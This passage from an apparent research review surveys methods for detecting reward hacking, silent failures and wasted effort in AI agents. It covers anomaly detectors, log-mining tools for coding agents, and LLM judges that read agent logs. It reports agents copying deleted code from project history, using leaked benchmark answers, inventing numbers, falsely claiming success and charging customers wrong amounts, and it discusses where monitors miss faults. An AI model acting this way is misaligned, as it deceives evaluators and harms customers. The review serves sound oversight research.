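Every detector fell below 60 percent on at least one task. The range did best on the epidemic, perhaps because tightening the rules early takes only a few unusual decisions. Both means were close to guessing on the task where policies blocked the ramp, although that fault is the easiest for a person to see. This is possibly because the trusted policy for this task, which has a single layer of four units, drives so crudely that good policies differ from it too.

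These percentages also depend on very few policies. The task in the top row has 7 problematic and 3 acceptable policies, which makes 21 pairs, and 81.0 percent means the detector ranked 17 of the 21 correctly. Pan and colleagues also report the F1 score, an average of precision and recall that is high only when both are high, at whichever threshold gives the best result. All three detectors reached 0.824 on this task. Flagging every policy would have given the same score, because recall would be 100 percent and precision 70 percent.

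### False alarms when bad runs are rare

About half of Polynomaly's policies (38 of 74) are problematic. Bad behavior may be much rarer in ordinary use, and a larger share of a detector's flags would then be wrong. Suppose that 1 percent of 10,000 runs are bad, and that a detector catches 90 percent of the bad runs and wrongly flags 5 percent of the good ones. It flags 90 of the 100 bad runs and 495 of the 9,900 good ones, so only about 15 percent of its 585 flags are correct.

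In general, if p is the share of bad runs, r the recall and f the share of good runs wrongly flagged,

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

For half of this detector's flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about 0.9 percent of good runs. Raising its recall to 100 percent would increase precision only slightly, to about 17 percent.

Such a detector can still save work. A person who reads the 585 flagged runs finds 90 of the 100 bad ones without reading the other 9,415. But if the detector stopped every run it flagged, it would interrupt more than five good runs for each bad one.

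### Language-model agents

Researchers have since applied anomaly detection to language-model agents, usually to single runs rather than whole policies. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied agents that served simulated airline and retail customers. Failing agents mostly gave up without an error message and ended with a fluent reply. A database showed whether they had completed the request.

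Naagarajan and Streif built their reference from successful runs alone. Their detector reads the agent's activations, the numbers inside its network, just before each step. If h_t is the list of d activations at step t, and μ and σ are the means and standard deviations over successful runs, the distance is

z_t = ‖(h_t − μ) / σ‖ / √d

The anomaly score of a run is its largest z_t. Over 660 runs, this score had an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.716 for step count, 0.640 for transcript length, and 0.433 for an LLM judge asked whether the run had succeeded. Correcting for transcript length lowered the detector's AUROC to 0.679, so part of its advantage came from differences in length. On a smaller set of failures without tool errors, its AUROC was 0.624.

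If the threshold flags 10 percent of good runs, 25 percent of the flagged runs are real failures when 5 percent of all runs fail, and 6 percent are when 1 percent fail. By the formula above, these figures imply that the detector catches about 63 percent of failures (its recall). Because most flags are false, Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the detector to rank runs for human review. Engineers would have to rebuild the reference for each new agent and kind of task.

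Other studies report higher scores on easier tests. In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on normal runs from two systems of cooperating agents. It classified 96 percent of runs correctly on one system and 89 percent on the other, compared with 98 and 94 percent for a second detector that had also seen labeled anomalies. But they counted a run as anomalous if it used any tool or agent twice, and tool and step counts were among the detectors' most useful inputs, so the detectors could do much of the task by counting. Around 60 percent of the runs were anomalous. The anomalies that both detectors missed were mostly short runs that had taken a wrong path without repeating anything.

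Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked directly for wasted effort in *TrajAD*. To make a third of their anomalies, they had a language model insert loops or detours into completed tasks. A small model trained on examples of all their anomaly types had a recall of 82.5 percent and a precision of 82.9 percent, while four models without this training had recalls between 28 and 70 percent. Half of the test runs were anomalous, which implies that the trained model wrongly flagged about 17 percent of normal runs. If only 1 percent of runs were anomalous, only about 5 percent of the runs it flagged would be anomalous.

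The way a detector summarizes a run also matters. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) turned each step of a run into a list of numbers, averaged the lists, and applied standard outlier detectors. The detectors had F1 scores between 0.53 and 0.69, while flagging every run would have given about 0.63. Averaging hides one strange step among many ordinary ones. A network that read the steps in order reached 0.88 to 0.94, although the anomalies it was tested on had been written by GPT-5 for that purpose.

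Anomaly detection is mainly useful for faults that nobody has labeled yet. When engineers have labeled examples of a fault, ordinary classifiers may be a better choice. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined customer-service agents that falsely reported finishing a task. Simple text classifiers trained on such cases reached an AUROC of 0.83 on new tasks, while no LLM judge exceeded 0.65.

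### Comparing groups of agents

An LLM judge also detects cheating better when it can compare runs. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested how well models identified cheating in 517 artificial coding runs. GPT-5.2's F1 score, averaged over cheating and honest runs, was 45 percent when it saw runs one at a time and 63 percent when it saw them in groups. Models did better when a group contained more honest runs.

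*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) compares groups of agents but leaves the judgment to a person. A language model summarizes each action, and the tool places similar summaries close together on a map, then highlights regions where one group has more actions than the others. On Commit0, a benchmark in which agents must rewrite deleted code, this revealed that the model MiniMax-M2.5 often copied the original code from the project's history. After the maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0 to 18.8 percent.

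In three tests, the tool ranked a confirmed case of cheating about fourth or higher, 6 to 23 times earlier than a random order would. Comparing groups made a large difference in only one test. In the other two, starting with the densest regions of a single group's map worked about as well.

### When the better policy is the outlier

A large distance from the reference does not show whether a policy is worse or better. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* describes an experiment that used an older policy's logs to estimate how well new policies would play the word game Wordle. Such estimates rely on log entries where the older policy acted as the new one would, and the effective sample size measures how much usable evidence remains. It was 0.00 for every confirmed cheating policy tested and 0.03 for the best honest improvement, which was also below the researcher's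 limit for a reliable estimate. None of six diagnostic measures was specific to cheating.

One response is to weigh the distance against the improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Here r is the correlation between the two rewards under the reference policy, and each gain is measured in standard deviations of its own reward. The χ² term measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over situations and actions. With r = 0.9, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 4, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.14 standard deviations. With χ² = 9, the true reward may still have risen, but the formula no longer guarantees it. To use the formula, engineers need to estimate r, which requires some measurements of the true reward. The new policy must also avoid every combination of situation and action that the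 reference policy never reaches, and a policy with a new strategy may fail to do so.

Small differences in action can add up, so the χ² term includes the situations a policy reaches. In the insulin simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference at each step led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Polynomaly's detectors compare only the choice of action in each situation, so they could rate such a policy as nearly normal.

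Even a perfect measure of distance would not determine which policy is better. Pan and colleagues treated a diabetic patient's expected costs as the true reward and health risk as the flawed proxy. In the same kind of simulation, Laidlaw and colleagues treated health as the true reward and used a proxy that emphasized the cost of insulin. A policy that spends more on insulin to reduce risk could therefore be problematic in the first study and an improvement in the second.

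Anomaly detection also misses faults that the reference shares. In Pan and colleagues' Atari game, some agents exploited a bug that froze their plane at the start of a level and earned a high reward for surviving without shooting. If a trusted policy had used the bug too, these agents would have looked normal. On Commit0, four other models' scores also fell by about 12 points after the fix. MiniMax-M2.5 stood out because it copied more often than they did. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their signal weakens when a fault is equally common in every group.

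Similarly, comparing KataGo with other top Go programs would probably have missed its errors about rings of stones, because those programs make the same errors. Comparing it with amateur players might have flagged the errors, along with many moves where KataGo was right and the amateurs were wrong.

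## Coding agents that fix the bug after wasted work

The coding agents Claude Code and OpenCode fixed the same bug in pytest, a tool for testing Python programs. Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.6, took 10 steps, and none of its actions failed. OpenCode, running GLM-5, took 49 steps and repeatedly recovered from failed actions. Engineers usually rank coding agents by resolve rate, the share of tasks in which the final code passes the benchmark's tests, and by that metric the two runs are equal. Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) use these two runs in *What Resolve Rate Hides* to introduce TraceProbe, a tool that looks for such differences in thousands of logs.

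A reader can tell from the two logs which agent struggled, but reading thousands of logs is impractical. Researchers have therefore turned to behavior mining, which suits coding agents because their logs list every search, edit and test.

### Turning a log into a short sequence

Each coding agent combines a model with a framework, the software that supplies the model's tools, instructions and workflow. Frameworks write their logs in different formats, so mining starts with translating them into a common one. TraceProbe sorts every action into one of nine types, such as searching, reading a file, editing a file or running a command. It also records the action's target and result, for example whether an edit failed, remained at the end, or was overwritten by a later edit. Fixed rules assign these labels, so the same log always gets the same labels.

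Here is an invented run of ten steps:

| Step | Action | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for "parse_date" | S |
| 2 | Read dates.py | R |
| 3 | Read utils.py | R |
| 4 | Read dates.py | R |
| 5 | Search for "timezone" | S |
| 6 | Read dates.py | R |
| 7 | Edit dates.py (fails because the text to replace isn't there) | W |
| 8 | Read dates.py | R |
| 9 | Edit dates.py (succeeds) | W |
| 10 | Run the tests | T |

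The log shrinks to SRRRSRWRWT, which simple rules can check. TraceProbe flags repeated reading when an agent reads the same file at least three times within ten actions without editing it in between. Steps 2, 4 and 6 meet this rule. A search loop requires at least ten searches or reads in a row with no edit or test, and the longest stretch here is six. Oscillation requires at least two read–edit–read cycles on one file in which the edit fails or a later edit undoes it. This run has only one, in steps 6 to 8. The agent also tested its work after the last edit, so TraceProbe would flag the run only for repeated reading.

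*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses an even shorter alphabet, with L for locating the bug, P for patching it and V for validating the patch. Its tool, Graphectory, would compress the example to L₆PLPV, where the subscript gives the number of consecutive steps. Running a test before the first edit counts as L, because it helps to find the bug, and running it after an edit counts as V.

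Mining can also start without named patterns. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) cut each run into overlapping sequences of four actions. The example contains seven of them: SRRR, RRRS, RRSR, RSRW, SRWR, RWRW and WRWT. Each occurs only once, so one short run isn't enough to find a pattern. The method counts sequences over many runs and compares successful runs with failed ones.

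### Waste in successful runs

Shu and colleagues ran five combinations of model and framework on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports and other issues from Python projects. This gave 2,500 runs, of which 1,815 solved the task. The table shows how many runs contained each pattern. Easy tasks would take a person under 15 minutes to fix, and hard tasks would take more than an hour.

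| Pattern | Successful runs | Failed runs | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search loop | 41.1% | 56.1% | 34.2% | 67.6% |
| Repeated reading | 34.0% | 44.7% | 25.5% | 51.6% |
| Repeating the same search query | 9.6% | 11.4% | 7.7% | 12.9% |
| Oscillation | 5.0% | 8.8% | 3.4% | 13.8% |
| No test or other check at the end | 63.2% | 58.2% | 60.1% | 63.1% |
| Claiming success without a passing check | 7.6% | 9.5% | 8.0% | 8.0% |

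Two in five successful runs therefore contained a search loop, and a third contained repeated reading. TraceProbe also measures the share of a run's actions that failed or that later edits undid. The medians below cover all runs, including unsuccessful ones.

| Framework and model | Resolve rate | Median steps | Median share of actions failed or undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 78.4% | 24 | 10% |
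| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 77.4% | 27 | 7% |
| OpenCode, GLM-5 | 71.6% | 33 | 12% |
| OpenCode, Opus 4.6 | 71.4% | 17 | 8% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 64.2% | 14 | 20% |

In OpenCode, GLM-5 and Opus 4.6 had almost the same resolve rate, but GLM-5 took nearly twice as many steps. Run length is still an unreliable measure of waste, because OpenCode with GPT-5.4 had the shortest runs but wasted the largest share of its actions.

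The patterns are also poor predictors of whether a particular run failed. Based on the figures, about 1,130 of the 2,500 runs contained a search loop, and about 750 of those still solved the task. The failure rate was 34 percent for runs with a loop and 22 percent for runs without one. Rejecting every run with a search loop would discard about two successful runs for each failed one.

Task difficulty explains part of even this difference, because agents both fail more often and search longer on hard tasks. If loops depended only on whether a task was easy, medium or hard, they would still be about 6 percentage points more common in failed runs. The actual gap is 15 points, so difficulty explains at least two-fifths of it, and probably more, since three levels are a crude measure. Shu and colleagues conclude that, across a whole collection of runs, the patterns mainly indicate task difficulty,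 and they present them as a way to choose which runs to inspect.

They then applied the same rules to 266 Python tasks from a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Search loops appeared in 65 percent of runs, up from 45 percent, and remained more common in failures than in successes. Oscillation and repeated queries, which had been more common in failures, were now more common in successes.

Comparing two runs on the same task removes the effect of task difficulty. TraceProbe can align a failed run with a successful one and find where they diverge. Differences in which files the agents read or edited were a weak clue, since agents can reach a correct fix after looking in different places. Differences at the level of individual functions were more informative. Failed runs typically first diverged from successful ones at this level about 20 steps before the failed run ended, early enough for a monitor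 to notice, although the divergence doesn't prove what caused the failure.

TraceProbe's rule for flagging agents that claim success without a passing check looks doubtful. About 38 percent of runs had a recognized check near the end, and 73 percent of runs solved the task, yet the tool recorded a passing check in only 1 to 4 percent of runs, depending on the setting. It probably fails to recognize most passing tests, so many of the flagged agents may have had a passing check.

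### Graphectory's nine patterns

Liu and colleagues studied 4,000 runs in which two frameworks, SWE-agent and OpenHands, each attempted the same 500 tasks with four models. Graphectory draws every run as a graph in which each distinct action is a point and arrows show the order, so a repeated action shows up as a loop. The researchers inspected 15 percent of the graphs by hand, half from successful runs and half from failed ones. They named the wasteful patterns, turned them into rules, and searched all 4,000 runs for them.

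| Stage | Pattern | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Locating | Repeated view | Returns to a file or folder it has already viewed |
| Locating | Zoom out | Enters the wrong folder and goes back up |
| Locating | Scroll | Views overlapping parts of the same file |
| Locating | Overly deep zoom | Opens one file after another in the same place before finding the bug, if it finds it at all |
| Patching | Unresolved retry | Makes several failed edits to a file and never succeeds |
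| Patching | Edit reversion | Undoes an edit that had worked |
| Patching | Text not found | Tries to replace text that is not in the file |
| Patching | No-effect edit | Replaces text with identical text |
| Patching | Ambiguous target | Tries to replace text that occurs in several places |

In an extreme case of unresolved retry, SWE-agent with the small model Devstral issued replacement commands for one file 183 times, until it reached its cost limit.

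The locating and patching patterns also occurred in successful runs, but less often than in failed runs, which tended to combine several of them. Claude Sonnet 4 solved more tasks than the weaker models but showed more of these inefficiencies overall, while the weaker models had more trouble with editing. A long search may therefore partly reflect thoroughness, but an edit that replaces text with itself is hard to justify.

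Two successful runs in this study complicate the lesson of the pytest example. Devstral and DeepSeek-V3, both in SWE-agent, fixed the same bug in the web framework Django with nearly identical patches. In Devstral's run, L₅P₅LPV, the model edited the file line by line, repeated a failed edit, looked again, and finally ran a test. In DeepSeek-V3's run, L₆P, the model went in and out of the wrong folder, made a single edit, and submitted it without running anything. The shorter run involved less wasted editing, but DeepSeek-V3 had no evidence that its patch worked.

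### Four-action sequences

Bouzenia and Pradel took 40 runs each from RepairAgent, AutoCodeRover and OpenHands, about ten of which succeeded for each agent. They sorted the actions into eight categories, including exploring files, generating a fix, running tests and explaining the problem. They looked for recurring patterns in sequences of four actions, which gave a richer set than sequences of five or six.

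RepairAgent's successful runs commonly alternated between proposing a fix and reading or explaining the code. In its failed runs, it often proposed one fix after another. OpenHands's failed runs had more stretches in which it only searched, or only fixed and tested. Bouzenia and Pradel identify three habits as wasteful or risky: repeating an action without using its result, proposing several fixes without a test, and finishing without proper validation.

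These comparisons are suggestive at best. With ten successes per agent, one or two odd runs can change which sequences look typical. Repetition may also result from failure rather than cause it, because an agent keeps trying until it fixes the bug or runs out of steps. RepairAgent's failures averaged 40 steps, which is its limit, and its successes averaged 22. AutoCodeRover leaves out testing by design, so the absence of tests in its logs reflects the framework more than any decision the agent made.

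A short alphabet of action labels also discards a lot of information. On one bug, RepairAgent had a correct patch available by step 6 but submitted an empty fix by mistake while trying to improve the patch. It then claimed that its earlier fixes had not worked and continued to step 38. In the action sequence, an empty fix has the same label as a real one. Bouzenia and Pradel understood what had happened because they also read the agent's written reasoning and compared it with its actions.

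### The same behavior in different frameworks

A pattern that indicates trouble in one framework could be normal in another. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, tested this with 64,380 public runs on SWE-bench Verified, from 126 combinations of model and framework. Within each combination they compared every successful run with every failed one. The effect of a behavior is the share of these pairs in which the successful run had less of it, minus the share in which it had more. They then counted how many combinations pointed each way. (For testing after an edit, which a run either does or doesn't do, they used a similar measure of association.)

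| Behavior | Less of it goes with success | More of it goes with success |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | 111 | 4 |
| Revisits | 113 | 3 |
| Backtracking | 102 | 8 |
| Share of actions spent exploring | 61 | 44 |
| Error rate | 47 | 48 |
| Testing after an edit | 33 | 50 |
| Share of actions spent testing | 29 | 55 |

The revisit rate is the share of consecutive action pairs that have already occurred in the run. Ma and colleagues put searching and reading in one category, exploration (E), so the ten-step example becomes EEEEEEMEMT, with M for modifying the code. Five of its nine consecutive pairs repeat an earlier one, so the revisit rate is 56 percent. The full version also distinguishes early steps from late ones and marks steps that follow an error. Backtracking counts pairs that match the pair two places earlier.

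Chance would produce an almost even split, like the one for error rate, if errors had no effect in any framework, but the effects varied more than chance would explain. Ma and colleagues estimate that real differences between combinations account for about 69 percent of the variation in the effect of errors, and 75 percent for testing after an edit. Errors therefore seem to indicate different things for different agents. One plausible reason is that some frameworks are built around quick cycles of editing and testing, where errors are part of persistent repair, while in a long exploratory run they suggest that the agent is stuck. The logs alone can't confirm this explanation.

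The agreement about revisits and backtracking offers more hope of a general warning sign, but the two measures are not independent. Both are so closely tied to the length and complexity of a run that Ma and colleagues treat them as versions of one measure. Hard tasks produce long runs and many failures in every framework, so difficulty could explain part of this agreement too.

Even where the direction of the relationship between length and failure is stable, a fixed cutoff such as "stop after 40 steps" doesn't carry over well. The framework explained 64 percent of the variation in how strongly length was related to failure, compared with 10 percent for model family. The 64 percent is somewhat inflated, because randomly shuffled framework labels would have explained 33 percent on average, but it is still well above chance.

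Shu and colleagues found that the framework had a similar effect when they held the model fixed. With Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, repeated reading appeared in 43.6 percent of OpenCode's runs and 16.9 percent of Claude Code's, although both solved similar shares of the tasks. A team that switched from Claude Code to OpenCode and saw repeated reading more than double might wrongly conclude that its agent had become worse.

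### Catching waste while the agent works

Engineers at Meta have used pattern detection on agents that their colleagues use every day. In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) began with runs that users had marked with a "Dislike" button, grouped the complaints into categories, and had a language model look for those categories in about 42,800 ordinary runs. The model flagged 29.2 percent of these runs, sometimes in more than one category. The agent failed to follow instructions in 16.0 percent of runs, repeatedly misused its tools in 14.0 percent, made unrequested changes in 6.6 percent, and got stuck in a loop in 5.2 percent.

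Only the loops and tool failures are wasted work in the sense used in the other studies, and the logs don't show how many of these runs ended well. The rates are also estimates, because Nanda and colleagues required at least 80 percent of the classifier's flags to be correct and don't report how many problems it missed. Using a newer or stronger model didn't reduce every problem. Opus 4.5 ignored instructions less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (13.2 percent of runs, compared with 18.7 percent) but got into loops more often (3.6 percent, compared with 2.2 percent).

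The Wink system checks the log in the background every few steps. When it detects a problem, it inserts a reminder for the agent that the user cannot see. For example, if the agent keeps reading an unchanged file, Wink reminds it to use the copy it already has.

| Runs with Wink's reminders | Number | Agent recovered |
|---|---|---|
| One reminder | 5,194 | 90.9% |
| Several reminders | 5,360 | 79.1% |

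These recovery rates probably overstate how much the reminders help. An LLM judge decided whether the agent had recovered, and its precision was about 86 percent in a manual check of some tens of runs. The rate for runs with one reminder is also inflated because any run where Wink flagged a second problem was counted in the other row. Most importantly, the table has no comparison group. Some agents would have recovered without help, and Nanda and colleagues saw cases where the agent had recovered before the reminder arrived.

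They also ran two experiments with comparison groups. In one, Wink found a problem in 18.6 percent of its checks on runs it only monitored, and in 15.1 percent on runs where it also sent reminders. In the other, a 15-day trial on live traffic, reminders reduced the text that agents processed per session by 5.3 percent and the number of times engineers had to step in by 4.2 percent. The share of failed tool calls fell from 5.29 to 5.07 percent. The trial averages include many sessions with nothing to fix, which dilutes the effect, but a reduction of a few percent is much more modest than a recovery rate of 91 percent.

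Liu and colleagues tried a similar monitor in SWE-agent. It intervened when the agent repeated a cycle of actions, skipped a phase such as validation, or stayed in one phase for too long. They tested it on 86 tasks where these problems had recurred across runs. With Devstral, the average run fell from 99.5 steps to 39.6, and runs with the two DeepSeek models were about a third shorter. The number of solved tasks rose from 9 to about 19.

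The increase in solved tasks is hard to trust because the two conditions had different standards. Without the monitor, a task counted as solved only if the agent solved it in each of two or three runs. The result with the monitor seems to come from a single run. An agent that solves a task half the time has a 50 percent chance of passing one run but only a 25 percent chance of passing two, so the score could double without any help from the monitor. The reduction in steps is better evidence, although the monitor deletes some repeated steps from the log, which may make the run look cleaner than it was.

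### When repetition is prudent

When Liu and colleagues inspected what their detector had flagged during validation, they judged none of it wasteful. An agent that runs the same tests after every edit learns something new each time, because the code has changed. Claude Sonnet 4 regularly ran several rounds of tests before submitting, which made its runs longer, but a careful programmer might do the same.

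A sensible way to tell checking from dithering is to look at whether anything changed between two identical actions. TraceProbe does this in a limited way, by resetting its count of repeated reads when a file is edited. Bouzenia and Pradel likewise give the example of rerunning a test without changing the code. This criterion still flags some useful work. A test that fails only intermittently is worth running twice on the same code. An agent that reads a long file in three parts triggers TraceProbe's rule for repeated reading, even though it has seen each line only once. Graphectory's scroll pattern is stricter because it requires the parts to overlap, but agents often read overlapping parts because they can't tell in advance where a function ends.

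Skipped checks are just as ambiguous. Agents in Shu and colleagues' study skipped a final check slightly more often when they succeeded than when they failed. An agent may have tested its work earlier, or the fix may have been so simple that it worked anyway. But submitting an unchecked patch is still risky, even when it passes. Penalizing these patterns during training might produce agents that read and test less, since skipping a test is the easiest way to avoid repeating one.

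### Patterns nobody has named

Fixed rules, like the measures of robot motion, detect only faults that someone has already described. Graphectory has no rules for kinds of waste that were missing from the hand-inspected sample or that Liu and colleagues did not recognize.

Sequence mining needs less advance knowledge, but it favors common behaviors. Liu and colleagues also mined sequences of phases, and kept only those that appeared in at least 30 percent of the runs in a group. Successful runs on easy tasks often followed a plain LPV sequence, while Devstral's failed runs on hard tasks in SWE-agent typically contained four rounds of patching and validating. This threshold would exclude a habit that appeared in 5 percent of a group's runs, however much work it wasted.

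A language model can help extend the vocabulary by suggesting new labels. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a catalog of 10 broad actions and 120 specific ones from published descriptions of agents. Their labeling tool assigns each piece of a log to a category and suggests a new category when none fits. In 100 SWE-agent runs, it identified planning, evaluating and reflecting, which an earlier analysis of the agent's commands had not separated. But a new label doesn't establish that the action it describes is wasteful.

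Grouping can also come before naming. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (David, Mulian and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for agents in general that repeats one task many times, groups similar outputs, and has a language model name each group. A person or a model then decides once which group is preferable. The reported experiments used the benchmarks' own pass or fail labels instead, so they don't show how well the method works when a person or a model makes that decision.

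Like anomaly detection, comparing good runs with bad ones misses defects that both groups share, so David and colleagues add a separate check for them. Rules about waste would also miss an efficient run in which the agent took a forbidden shortcut, so some researchers have language models read the logs directly.

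## Reading the logs of agents that passed their benchmarks

A language model can read an agent's log with a question in mind, such as whether the agent solved the task or found the answer online. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, used the method on part of a very large test of agents. They carried out 21,730 runs with 9 models on 9 benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000, and had a model read 2,184 logs from four of the benchmarks:

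- AssistantBench, where agents search the web to answer practical questions
- CORE-Bench, where they reproduce the results of published papers by running the papers' code
- SciCode, where they write scientific algorithms
- τ-bench Airline, where they serve airline customers played by another language model

### From a question to a flag

The team used Docent, a tool from the AI research organization Transluce. A single log can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process), as Transluce points out, so people can read only a few in full. Kapoor and colleagues worked in four steps:

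1. They wrote a simple question for each of six topics. These were broken instructions, tool failures, recovery from errors, double-checking, obstacles in the environment, and cheating.
2. They tried the questions on logs and sharpened each one into a rubric, usually a decision tree written in ordinary language. For AssistantBench, "tool failure" became at least two failed attempts in a row at the same navigation step, with no change of approach.
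3. GPT-5 applied the rubric to every log and flagged the runs that matched.
4. People read samples of the flagged runs and counted how many flags were right.

The second step takes most of the thought. Transluce warns in its documentation that LLM judges read rubrics literally and often focus on a phrase in a way its author didn't intend. People recognize cheating easily but find it hard to define. Docent therefore included an assistant that drafted a rubric from sample logs and asked the user about unclear cases. Transluce now recommends a plan that combines database queries with steps in which a model reads the results. The user reviews and edits this plan.

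People confirmed 87 percent of 49 flags for broken instructions on AssistantBench, 94 percent of 36 such flags on τ-bench, and all 31 flags for double-checking on CORE-Bench. Even 31 correct flags out of 31 are compatible with a true precision of about 91 percent. A larger gap is that none of these samples tested the cheating rubrics. Kapoor and colleagues also didn't measure recall, because finding missed cases requires reading long unflagged logs.

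### Looked-up answers and wrong credit cards

On AssistantBench, the team found eight cases in which an agent came across the benchmark's answer, either in a copy of the dataset on the sharing site Hugging Face or in a research paper. In two of the three cases that the paper describes, the agent continued without using it.

Guessing was another shortcut. One CORE-Bench agent had to run a paper's code to learn which of two scheduling programs used more energy. When it couldn't run the full simulation, it based its answer on how such programs typically behave. Another agent edited the paper's code to include numbers it had made up.

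Many runs that passed had also broken an instruction. On AssistantBench, GPT-5 flagged 45 percent of successful runs, mostly for answers that the agent's research didn't fully support. For example, an agent might find the nearest bar and say it has wheelchair access without checking. On CORE-Bench, GPT-5 flagged 28 percent of successful runs for final reports with the wrong field names or data types. This figure is harder to interpret because the benchmark's grader had accepted the same reports. Either the grader is lenient or some of the flags are wrong, and nobody checked these flags by hand.

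The airline logs contained actions that would cost real customers money. The paper lists eight, and in three of them the agent charged the wrong payment method. In one of those three, Claude Opus 4.1 made a purchase on the wrong credit card and could not reverse it. Kapoor and colleagues give these as examples and don't report how often such actions occurred. The runs may not have passed the benchmark, since τ-bench compares the final booking records with the expected ones and a wrong card should normally count as a failure. But the score doesn't show how bad a failure was, because an agent that declines to act and an agent that charges $2,010 to a customer with a $1,000 budget both get zero.

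### A leak in the test itself

All eight airline cases came from an agent whose results the team later threw out. The agent, from τ-bench's official code repository, gave the model worked examples before each task. When the team used Docent to read the logs, it found that these examples included tasks from the test. By then the team had spent about $1,000 on the runs. The leaked examples are unlikely to have caused the wrong charges, but a rate calculated from these runs would be a poor estimate for other agents.

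No one would have found this leak by looking at scores, since a leak only raises them. Logs can also reveal scores that are too low. AssistantBench told agents to return a blank answer if they couldn't find the information, but the surrounding software told them to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some agents therefore explained why they were abstaining, and the grader marked the explanation wrong. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) later checked τ-bench Airline for such problems. They measured how often agents solved the same task five times out of five, and found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had made this rate understate the best agents' ability by nearly 50 percent.

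### Successes that broke the rules

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) used a method called Procedure-Aware Evaluation to judge how agents reached their results as well as whether they succeeded. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each airline and retail task in τ-bench. They then had GPT-5 read every log alongside the company policy the agent was supposed to follow.

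In one airline run, a customer asked Mistral's agent to upgrade a ticket from Newark to Chicago from basic economy to economy. The agent said the difference would be $69, without having looked up the fare. The customer agreed to pay $69 from a gift card. The agent made the upgrade, and the system charged $209. The run received full marks because the final booking matched the expected one. The method's four main checks apply to it as follows:

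| Check | What it compares | In this run |
|---|---|---|
| Data faithfulness | What the agent saw and what it said | Failed, because no search had returned the $69 |
| Policy faithfulness | The written policy and what the agent said about it | No violation reported |
| Policy compliance | The written policy and what the agent did | Failed, because the customer had not confirmed the real amount |
| Execution consistency | What the agent said it did and what it did | No violation reported |

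Cao and colleagues overstate the agent's faults in this run in two places. They accuse it of inventing an original price of $131, because the records showed a payment of $161. But the new fare was $340, and $340 minus the $209 charge is $131, so the booking system seems to have used the same figure. They also write that the customer left believing the upgrade had cost $69, although the agent's next message gave the $209 charge. The agent still committed the main violation, which was charging three times the agreed amount without asking again.

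To count as a clean success, a run had to pass these four checks and two more, which test whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and whether it answered every question. Each check gives a score of 1 or 0, and the method multiplies all the scores by the benchmark's own result, so a run with any violation scores 0.

| Agent and domain | Success rate | Clean success rate | Four out of four | Four out of four, all clean |
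|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 58% | 24% |
| Kimi, retail | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% |
| Mistral, retail | 68% | 16% | 46% | 3% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi, airline | 48% | 30% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral, airline | 40% | 9% | 18% | 2% |

The share of recorded successes that contained at least one violation ranged from 27 percent (GPT-5) to 78 percent (Mistral, airline). In retail, Mistral had a higher success rate than Kimi but a lower clean success rate. GPT-5 ranked first throughout.

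The four-out-of-four figures fall so far partly because a task counts only if all 24 separate judgments favor the agent. If the judge wrongly failed only 5 percent of clean runs, about 19 percent of tasks with four clean runs would lose credit.

The violations also differ greatly in seriousness, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge. Kimi lost credit in one run because it told a customer that basic economy tickets can't be modified but didn't mention that the customer could still upgrade the cabin. This omission counts as much as an unauthorized charge. The 27–78 percent range therefore measures how often agents departed from procedure in any way, and the rate of serious harm must be lower.

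### What people found in 131 flagged runs

Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that GPT-5 had flagged and agreed with it on 124.

| Agent | Runs flagged | Confirmed | Most common kind of violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32 | 30 | Actions against policy (35%) |
| Kimi | 36 | 34 | False statements about policy (48%) |
| Mistral | 63 | 60 | False statements about data (28%) |

In one of the seven false alarms, the judge flagged a correct transfer to a human agent as a policy violation. In a separate spot check of 150 judgments about other kinds of error, people agreed with 89 percent of them.

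GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the agents under test, and it ranked best. Models sometimes favor their own output, so the judging may have been biased. The manual review found that GPT-5's flags were about equally accurate for all three agents, which rules out bias in the accuracy of the flags. But people read only the runs that GPT-5 had flagged, so the review can't rule out that it overlooked more violations in its own runs. That bias would have to be large to change the ranking. Even if GPT-5 missed nothing in Kimi's runs, it would need to have missed violations in about a third of its own clean airline successes and over half of its own clean retail successes for the two models to tie. Using a second judge from another company, or manually reviewing a sample of unflagged runs, would have tested for this bias directly.

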